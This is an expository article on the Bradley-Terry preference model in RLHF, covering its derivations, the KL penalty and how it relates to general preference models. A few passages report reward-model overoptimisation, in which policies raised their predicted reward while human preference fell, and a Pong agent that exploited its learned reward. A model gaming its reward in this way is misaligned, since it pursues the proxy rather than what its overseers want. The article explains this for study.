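# The Bradley-Terry preference model in RLHF and its relation to general preference models

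## Learning from comparisons: the setting and the notation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, now most often a large language model, on people's judgements of its output. These judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a second model to many such choices. This model gives any response a numerical score, called its reward, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher rewards.

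Inferring scores from choices requires an assumption about how they are related, usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. The model assumes that each response has a hidden, or latent, reward, and that people choose the response with the higher reward more reliably as the gap between the rewards widens. General preference models represent only the probability that people prefer one response to the other in each pair, without assuming that these probabilities come from any set of rewards.

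### Why people compare instead of scoring

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a number after each attempt, and shifts towards whatever got higher numbers. In a video game, the number can be the score. Nobody has a formula for how good a summary is, so that number has to come from human judgments. Direct ratings, say on a scale from 1 to 10, are unreliable because one person may give a 7 to a summary that another would give a 5, and even one person's standards may drift over a long day of rating.

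Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human choices between pairs of short video clips. They reported from experience that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested whether comparisons lose information that scores would keep. They replaced the human with an oracle that knew the true reward, and fitted their reward model either to the oracle's comparisons or to each clip's true total reward. On the robot tasks the comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so much in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons therefore held up well even against scores more accurate than people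 would give.

Ratings are still used. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes scales on which annotators mark how much better one response is than the other, though developers often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Lambert also notes that the winner is only the better of the responses shown. Both may be wrong, and the comparison does not record this.

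### The classic pipeline

The core training loop of RLHF comes from Christiano and colleagues. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these choices, treating reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the agent on the predicted reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. One simulated robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

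Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, with about 65,000 comparisons. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

Most later work treats InstructGPT as the standard version of RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it at OpenAI on top of the language model GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. The InstructGPT pipeline has three steps.

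1. *A supervised model.* A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. A raw language model continues text; after this step it answers requests.
2. *Comparison data and a reward model.* For each of some 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one sitting produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model was itself a language model, with six billion parameters, whose final layer the team had swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training pushed the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one.
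3. *Policy training.* On another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all, the supervised model wrote responses and the reward model scored them. An algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) then made the high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty held the model near its starting point.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs. The results convinced most of the industry that the method worked. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time.

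In the second step, a labeler who ranks responses A, B and C cannot report that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. This holds even if the labeler would have given those answers when comparing each pair separately. Cycles can still appear when rankings from different labelers are pooled.

The penalty in the third step exists because the reward model is only an estimate. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found a related problem in the game of Pong. When they trained the reward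 model only on comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley over and over.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### Where preference-trained rewards stand now

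In 2022 human comparisons supplied nearly all the reward signal in this sort of training, but they no longer do. Lambert divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds another kind of reward, the rubric, where a language model scores each response against explicit criteria and combines the scores into one number.

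Verifiable rewards dominate in mathematics and coding, where a program can check answers against a known solution or a test suite. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists medicine, science and instruction following as areas without such a simple check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) states that preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference labels and can be opaque. Developers also combine the two kinds of reward. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-trained reward models for general behaviour.

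The penalty and the reward model are both used less than they were. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty, partly because a checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward. Where the reward still comes from people's preferences, the penalty is still used, and the question of what the reward means remains.

### Policies, penalties and the sigmoid

Let x be a prompt, and let y and y′ be two responses to it. A policy π is the language model viewed as a distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" in 90 samples out of 100, then π(yes | x) is about 0.9. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which policy training started, normally the supervised model. If it would answer "yes" to the same question with probability one half, then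 π_ref(yes | x) = 0.5.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In the example, "yes" contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), about 0.53, and "no" contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), about −0.16, for a total of 0.37 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two policies in the example gives 0.51, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though people in the field often call it one. In the order that RLHF uses, the divergence is large when a policy often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never write. For example, a policy that assigns probability one half to a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million has a divergence of about 6.2.

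The KL penalty multiplies this divergence by a weight β and subtracts it from the reward. Policy training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. (Theoretical papers often write η for 1/β.) Say that "yes" has reward 1 and "no" has reward 0. A policy that always answers "yes" earns the full reward of 1, at a divergence of 0.69. With β = 1 it nets 0.31, less than the 0.53 of the policy that says "yes" nine times in ten. With β = 0.1 it nets 0.93 and beats the other policy's 0.86. A small β lets training chase reward, and a large one holds the model near home.

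The last piece of notation is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any real number to a probability. For example, σ(0) = 0.5, σ(1) ≈ 0.73, σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. The sigmoid's inverse is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which maps 0.73 back to about 1.

### Preference probabilities and the general model

The preference probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the chance that an annotator, shown both responses to prompt x, chooses y over y′. If 70 out of 100 annotators choose y, it is about 0.7. It is a probability because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. In the InstructGPT study, labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard and labelers judged independently, the favoured response's preference probability would be about 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Real pairs surely vary, with this probability near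 1 for some and near 0.5 for others.

The probability also depends on who makes the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

A general preference model collects these probabilities for every pair of responses to every prompt. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, define it as any function that assigns each prompt and pair of responses a probability that the first beats the second. The two orders of a pair describe the same contest, so P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) must sum to 1. For a single prompt the model is just a table. Here is one for three responses, where each entry gives the chance that the row's response beats the column's:

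| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The only constraint on a general preference model is that entries mirroring each other across the diagonal sum to 1, which makes each diagonal entry 0.50.

This table is a Bradley-Terry table, the special case of a general preference model in which P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) for some reward function r, where σ is the sigmoid. Rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C reproduce every entry. If C instead beat A with probability 0.70, and A beat C with probability 0.30, the mirrored entries would still sum to 1, so the table would still be a valid general preference model. But A would usually beat B, B would usually beat C, and C would usually beat A. No three rewards can reproduce that, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's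 higher than A's.

Rewards have several advantages over a table of preference probabilities. A thousand responses to one prompt form 499,500 pairs, but a latent reward describes them with a thousand numbers. A reward model can also score a new response without comparing it to another, which the policy-training step requires. Finally, with rewards, the best response is the one with the highest number, whereas in the altered table every response loses to some other, so it is unclear what a policy should aim for. The risk is that the numbers describe preferences nobody has. The question is therefore when one number per response can replace the table, and what is lost or gained by replacing it.

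## How a hidden reward becomes a preference probability

The Bradley-Terry model has an older form that needs no sigmoid. Give each response a positive number p, its strength, and let the two responses in a pair win in proportion to their strengths:

P(A ≻ B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A response with strength 3 beats a response with strength 1 three times in four. To get from strengths to rewards, write each strength as p = e^r, then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A):

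P(A ≻ B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A is short for r(x, A), the reward of response A to prompt x. The two forms give the same probabilities. Reward models use the second because a neural network's output can be any real number, while a strength must be positive.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the strength form in 1929 to rate chess players, and called the numbers *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this history and collects about two dozen derivations of the formula, some from psychology and some from games, including the "winner stays on" rule at pub pool tables. Three matter most for RLHF, because each reveals a different assumption behind the reward.

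### Odds that multiply

The responses A, B and C from the earlier table have rewards 2, 1 and 0, so their strengths are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1. A beats B with odds of 7.39 to 2.72, or 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 0.731. B beats C with the same odds. A beats C with odds of 7.39 to 1, a probability of 0.881. The odds of A over C are always the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, which here is e × e = e². The log-odds therefore add, and each equals the difference between the two responses' rewards.

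The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the converse also holds. If odds multiply in this way for every three responses, then the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model with a latent reward for each response. To construct these rewards, we can give any one response a reward of 0 and every other response a reward equal to its log-odds of beating that one. The log-odds of any response beating another then equal the first response's reward minus the second's, as the model requires.

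One reason to accept this comes from an argument about sports teams that Thomas Jech made in 1983 and Hamilton and colleagues repeat. Suppose A and C never meet, so we can compare them only through B. If A beats B and B beats C, we count a win for A over C. If both results go the other way, we count a win for C, and if the results are mixed, we count no win for either. With the numbers above, A wins with probability 0.731² ≈ 0.53 and C wins with probability 0.269² ≈ 0.07. The ratio is again 7.39. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues found "a little bold". The argument assumes that A's margin over B is informative about A's margin over C. That is plausible if responses are better or worse in one respect, but less so if A beats B on accuracy while B beats C on tone.

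### A story of noisy judgement

If A has the higher reward, why does anyone choose B? The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an answer in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which dealt with people comparing things such as handwriting specimens or shades of grey. Each time an observer inspects a specimen, it makes a slightly different impression, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression on that occasion. In the notation of RLHF, the value that an annotator perceives in a response is

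U(y) = r(x, y) + ε(y)

where ε(y) is random noise, drawn independently for each response. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model follows from a different choice, the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)). The distribution has one peak, a long tail to the right and a standard deviation of about 1.28.

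The derivation takes three steps. First fix the value that the annotator perceives in A at some number t. The perceived value of B falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−(t − r_B))), which equals exp(−p_B e^(−t)) because p_B = e^(r_B). Next, the probability density of A's value at t is p_A e^(−t) exp(−p_A e^(−t)). Finally, multiply the two and integrate over every possible t:

P(A ≻ B) = ∫ p_A e^(−t) exp(−(p_A + p_B) e^(−t)) dt = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

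A wins whenever ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than r_A − r_B. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid.

In 1967, Thompson and Singh offered a reason to assume Gumbel noise beyond the fact that it yields the Bradley-Terry model, and Hamilton and colleagues retell it. Suppose an impression comes from many small stimuli. If the observer responds to their average, the noise is approximately normal and Thurstone's model follows. If the observer responds to the strongest, the noise is approximately Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, and the Bradley-Terry model follows. An annotator who judges a response by its most striking feature would fit the second description. Few people adopt the model for this reason, though. Gumbel noise gives a short formula, while normal noise gives an integral that has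 to be computed numerically.

The choice between the two models makes a large difference only when the gap between the rewards is large. The table compares them after scaling the normal noise so that both give a probability of 0.731 at a gap of 1.

| Reward gap | Gumbel noise (Bradley-Terry) | Normal noise (Thurstone) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.891 |
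| 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |

At a reward gap of 2, telling the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models apart would take thousands of comparisons, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. At a gap of 6.9, the worse response wins once in a thousand comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in a hundred thousand under Thurstone's model.

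Even a perfect fit to the sigmoid would not establish that the noise is Gumbel. A Gumbel distribution reflected so that its long tail points left still gives a logistic difference between two draws, so every pairwise probability stays the same. The two kinds of noise give different predictions only when people choose from three or more options.

### Luce's axiom and the trouble with near-duplicates

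R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise at all. Luce began with choices from larger sets. Suppose that annotators see A, B and C together and pick the best, choosing A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. Now remove C. Luce's choice axiom requires the remaining probabilities to keep their proportions, so A's share becomes 0.665/(0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731. In general, the probability of choosing y from a smaller set S is its probability of being the choice from the full set T, rescaled:

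P_S(y) = P_T(y) / Σ_{k in S} P_T(k)

The Bradley-Terry model is the case where S contains two responses and P_T(y) is the strength of y. Multiplying all the strengths by the same constant doesn't change the preference probabilities, so the strengths need not sum to 1.

Under the axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. This is a probabilistic version of a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce's motivation was that people often choose in stages, first narrowing the options and then picking from what is left. How they narrow the options should not affect the final probabilities for a simple decision, though Luce conceded that it probably would for a complex one.

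The standard objection to Luce's axiom dates from a 1960 review by the economist Gérard Debreu. *Debreu's choice model* gives it in its familiar form, with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus even, and the two buses are interchangeable, so each of the three options gets a third. The axiom therefore implies that driving falls from a half to a third, but the commuter would surely still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

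Two samples from the same language model often differ only in wording, much like the red and blue buses. The bus example causes no problem in pairwise data, because every pair is an even contest and three equal rewards reproduce that. A small change to the example does cause a problem. Let B+ be response B with a typo corrected, and let C be a quite different response that annotators like exactly as much as B. Perhaps 99% of annotators would prefer B+ to B. The odds are then 99 to 1 for B+ over B and even for B over C, so under Bradley-Terry 99% of annotators should also prefer B+ to C, though correcting one typo is very unlikely to have that effect.

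The mistake is to assume that the noise in an annotator's ratings of B and B+ is independent. An annotator who happens to overrate B will overrate B+ by about the same amount. This shared error cancels when the annotator compares B+ with B, so the tiny improvement decides the comparison, but it does not cancel when the annotator compares either one with C.

Luce's axiom also extends the model from pairs to whole rankings. The Plackett-Luce model, which takes its other name from the statistician Robin Plackett, treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response, remove it, pick the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is

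p_A/(p_A + p_B + p_C) × p_B/(p_B + p_C) = 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sorting the results gives exactly the Plackett-Luce distribution over rankings. The chance that one response ranks above another is then the Bradley-Terry probability. The Plackett-Luce model suits ranked data like InstructGPT's, although Ouyang and colleagues split the rankings into pairs. It inherits the red bus/blue bus problem in full, and Fang and colleagues attribute its continued use to mathematical convenience.

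### The zero point is free for every prompt

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so rewards of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. For a single list of chess players, statisticians easily remove this ambiguity by fixing one player's rating at zero or making all the ratings sum to zero. In RLHF the freedom is much larger, because annotators compare two responses only when both answer the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. If r(x, y) fits the preferences, so does r(x, y) + c(x) for any function c of the prompt.

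A reward of 5 for a poem and a reward of 3 for a piece of code therefore do not show that the poem is the better response. This does not affect policy training, because a policy chooses among responses to a given prompt. Adding c(x) to the reward raises every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. It becomes a problem when developers compare scores across prompts, for instance by scoring a large dataset and keeping the top 30% for further training.

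Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how much the offsets matter for that kind of selection. One of their pools held 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, each response rated by a human for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored the pool with six reward models and kept each model's top 30%. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the model's average score on a separate batch of responses to the same prompt from each score. The subtracted average is a pure c(x), so it cannot change the order of responses to the same prompt, but subtracting it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. That is a large loss, given that the original selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33 and a random selection would have averaged 2.83.

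Three of those six models had learned from pairwise preferences, and they lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Their offsets evidently carried information about quality, even though the Bradley-Terry formula does not constrain them. Presumably the networks generalise across prompts, so that qualities that make an answer good for one prompt also raise the scores of answers to other prompts. This depends on the particular network, and the preference data do not guarantee it.

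Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own small models on human ratings. They trained some to match both each prompt's average rating and the differences within the prompt, and others to match only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models that learned the averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those the other models selected. The models trained only on differences were slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. A benchmark that tests only comparisons within prompts would therefore have favoured the models that selected lower-rated responses.

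### The unit is the noise

The size of a reward has no meaning apart from the noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make this explicit by multiplying the Gumbel noise by a scale q(x) that can vary from prompt to prompt. The preference probability becomes

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / q(x) )

A reward gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2 gives a preference probability of 0.731, and so does a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1. From choices, we can infer only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets the noise scale q to 1 everywhere, which amounts to measuring reward in units of annotators' noise. Michel Bierlaire, who works on models of transport choice, warns in *Note on the scale parameter* that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it, and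 that this matters when someone applies the model in a specific context.

With the noise scale set to 1, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that the higher-reward one is preferred. A gap of 1 means that 73% of annotators prefer it. A 90% preference requires a gap of 2.2, 99% requires 4.6 and 99.9% requires 6.9, since each tenfold increase in the odds adds 2.3. Unanimity would require an infinite gap. Chess Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

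This unit measures how reliably people tell two responses apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. An obvious but harmless formatting error might produce a gap of 4, while a wrong drug dose that most annotators miss might produce a gap of 0.3. The reward model cannot correct for this because the annotators' choices contain no other measure of importance.

Careless labelling also distorts the unit. If annotators press the wrong button 2% of the time, no preference probability can exceed 0.98, and no measured gap can exceed 3.9. Suppose A is far better than B, and B is far better than C. Each of those pairs has a measured gap of 3.9, so A and C should be 7.8 apart, but comparing them directly also gives 3.9. The odds no longer multiply as Bradley-Terry requires, even though the annotators' actual opinions may be perfectly consistent.

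The unit of reward starts to matter during policy training. The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, so its weight β is measured in units of reward, which are units of noise. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. If one prompt is ambiguous and annotators are twice as noisy on it, its fitted reward gaps shrink by half, and the policy moves less on that prompt than it would on a clear one with the same underlying difference in quality. This caution may well be sensible, but it is a side effect of the unit that no developer chose.

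More comparisons of the same kind could not separate the noise from the reward, so Khorasani and colleagues also used annotators' reports of how strongly they preferred the winner. Preference datasets often have just one comparison per prompt, so the researchers trained a single network to predict a relative noise scale from features of the prompt, and limited its output to between one half and two. They do not claim to have recovered the annotators' true noise, and the fitted scale may also include errors from the models used to estimate it.

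### What "latent" means here

The reward is a latent variable, which means that we infer it from its effects and never observe it directly. The mathematics does not require the reward to be a quantity in the annotator's head that the reward model reads out with some error, and Thurstone was careful to avoid that assumption. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* leaves readers free to call the process behind a judgement "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical", because the law does not depend on what the process is. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone added that the proportions in the law are of similar judgements, not correct ones, since there is no objective standard of correctness. By the same reasoning, a high reward means that people tend to choose the response, even though it may be false.

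A quite different account of the mind gives the same probabilities. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets random utility beside perturbed utility, in which the person knows the rewards exactly but pays a cost for choosing precisely, perhaps because attention is limited. Let q be the probability of choosing A, and suppose that the person picks q to maximise

q · r_A + (1 − q) · r_B + H(q)

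where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest for a coin flip. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(q/(1 − q)) = r_A − r_B, and so q = σ(r_A − r_B). There is no noise in perception here, only a preference for not having to be exact. No number of pairwise choices could show which account is true.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one number per response is enough to reproduce every preference probability for a prompt. This can be false, as the corrected typo showed. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, and most practitioners would claim about the same.

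Thurstone's noise varied within one observer from moment to moment, but RLHF datasets pool many annotators, and much of the variation comes from annotators wanting different things. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate latent utility with Gumbel noise, then considers what happens when developers fit a single reward to everyone's choices. Suppose half the annotators place A above B by 3 units and the other half place B above A by 1 unit. The average gap of 1 would give a preference probability of 0.73, but the pooled probability is (σ(3) + σ(−1))/2 ≈ 0.61, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.45. For one pair of responses, some reward gap always reproduces the pooled probability unless the choice is unanimous. With three or more responses, a pooled population can have preferences that no single reward reproduces, even if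 every person in it follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

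## Which preferences have a latent reward

A little arithmetic on a table of preference probabilities shows whether any latent reward could have produced it. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, let

s(y, y′) = log( P(y ≻ y′ | x) / P(y′ ≻ y | x) )

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, call this the preference score. Swapping the two responses flips its sign. (The prompt stays fixed from here on, so the formulas leave out x.)

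### The log-odds have to add

Suppose that every probability in the table lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that every score is finite. Then, as I. J. Good proved, a latent reward exists if and only if, for every three responses A, B and C,

s(A, B) + s(B, C) = s(A, C)

The previous section showed that a latent reward makes the scores add.

For the converse, pick any response O as an anchor and let r(y) = s(y, O). For any two responses A and B, adding along the triple A, O, B gives

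s(A, B) = s(A, O) + s(O, B) = s(A, O) − s(B, O) = r(A) − r(B)

so every score is a reward difference, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, write the condition as a sum around a loop, s(A, B) + s(B, C) + s(C, A) = 0. The size of the sum measures how far a triple is from meeting the condition. The three small tables below include the A–C probability that a Bradley-Terry reward would require given the other two entries.

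| Table | P(A ≻ B) | P(B ≻ C) | P(A ≻ C) | Scores | Required P(A ≻ C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.881 |
| Flat | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.845 |
| Cyclic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39, 1.39, −1.39 | 0.941 |

The additive table is the familiar one with rewards 2, 1 and 0.

The flat table has a clear ranking, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, but it has no Bradley-Terry reward. Under the model, the 7 to 3 odds for A over B and for B over C multiply to 49 to 9 for A over C, which is a probability of 0.845 rather than the table's 0.7. Annotators would produce the flat table if they always knew which response was better but gave the wrong answer three times in ten, however large the difference. Transitivity is therefore not enough for the Bradley-Terry model, because the A–B and B–C probabilities must also determine the A–C probability.

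The cyclic table has no ranking, so it has no latent reward. Balduzzi and colleagues give a real example of a cycle from Go. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network beat a version that used a policy network 70% of the time. The policy-network version beat another program, Zen, in practically every game, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time.

The proof assumes finite scores, so it does not cover unanimous choices, which would require an infinite reward gap. Wu and colleagues restrict rewards further, to the interval from 0 to 1, so no preference probability can exceed σ(1), or about 0.731.

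### How much the assumption rules out

For K responses, a general preference model has one free parameter per pair, or K(K − 1)/2 in all. The Bradley-Terry model has one reward per response, but the zero point is arbitrary, so only K − 1 of them are free. For ten responses, the general model has 45 free parameters and the Bradley-Terry model has 9.

The difference is the number of independent equations that the table has to satisfy. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) gives it as (K − 1)(K − 2)/2, which is 36 for ten responses. The proof used the additivity condition only for triples that include the anchor. There are 36 of these, because each pair of the other nine responses forms one triple with the anchor. If those 36 triples satisfy the condition, so do the other 84 of the 120 possible triples.

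For K responses to a prompt, the Bradley-Terry model has 2/K as many free parameters as a general preference model. With two responses the numbers are equal, so a dataset with just one pair per prompt cannot contradict the model's assumption within a prompt. The assumption matters when one network must score all responses to all prompts, and when policy training compares responses that no annotator compared directly.

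With three or more responses, almost no table satisfies the equations exactly, so in practice what matters is how far a table is from the nearest Bradley-Terry table and whether that distance can be detected from comparisons. Makur and Singh (2024) built a statistical test for this in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. If every pair of n items is compared k times, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). The departure is roughly the typical difference between an entry and its counterpart in the nearest Bradley-Terry table. Quadrupling the number of items halves the smallest detectable departure, even if k stays the same. The test needs at least two judgements of the same pair.

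The additivity condition has an equivalent form involving a token that moves from one response to another with probability proportional to the chance that the other response would win. The table is Bradley-Terry exactly when, in the long run, the token moves between each pair equally often in both directions. On the additive table, the token spends 66.5% of its time on A and 24.5% on B. The rate of moves from A to B is proportional to 0.665 × 0.269, and the rate from B to A is proportional to 0.245 × 0.731. Both products are 0.179. On the cyclic table, the token spends a third of its time on each response but moves from A to C four times as often as from C to A, so it tends to circulate in one direction and the table is not Bradley-Terry.

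Makur and Singh point out that no test can check pairs that nobody compared. When pairs are missing, checking only triples is also not enough. Suppose annotators compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and nothing else. There is no complete triple to check, but if the four scores around this loop don't sum to zero, no reward exists. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, separate this kind of inconsistency, which appears only in longer loops, from the kind that appears in triangles. When pairs are missing, a reward exists exactly when the scores sum to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs.

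### Between Bradley-Terry and anything at all

Several conditions are less strict than the Bradley-Terry model but stricter than a general preference model. The rows of the next table run from the strictest condition to the weakest. Each example satisfies its own row's condition but fails the stricter ones, and lists the A–B, B–C and A–C probabilities in that order.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
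|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | P is the sigmoid of a reward difference | 0.731, 0.731, 0.881 |
| Score model with another link | P is some other strictly increasing function of a reward difference | 0.731, 0.731, 0.891 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then P(A ≻ C) is at least as large as both | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C | 0.99, 0.51, 0.52 |
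| General preference model | Mirrored entries sum to 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 |

People who rate game players draw the same distinctions. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that every game with exact Elo ratings is transitive, but not every transitive game has them. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games tend to be transitive without being additive.

The smallest change to the Bradley-Terry model keeps the reward and replaces only the sigmoid with another link function F, which turns a reward gap into a probability and satisfies F(−t) = 1 − F(t). Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal curve as its link and gives the probabilities in the second row of the table. Their scores are 1, 1 and 2.10, so the third is not the sum of the first two. Applying the inverse of Thurstone's link to the same probabilities gives numbers that do add, so these preferences have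 a latent reward even though they don't fit Bradley-Terry.

No strictly increasing link can fit the flat table. Under such a link, A must have a higher reward than B, and B a higher reward than C. The gap between A and C is then larger than either of the other gaps, so its probability must be larger too. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) allows links that are constant over some ranges, and a link that equals 0.7 for every positive gap does fit the flat table. But the rewards would then record only the order of the responses, and any numbers in the same order would fit equally well.

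Strong stochastic transitivity is defined without rewards and requires a single ranking in which a higher response does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. For three responses, this nearly guarantees that some rewards and increasing link function fit the preferences. A fit always exists if P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) and P(A ≻ C) are all above one half and P(A ≻ C) is strictly the largest. With four responses, even strict inequalities of this kind don't guarantee a fit.

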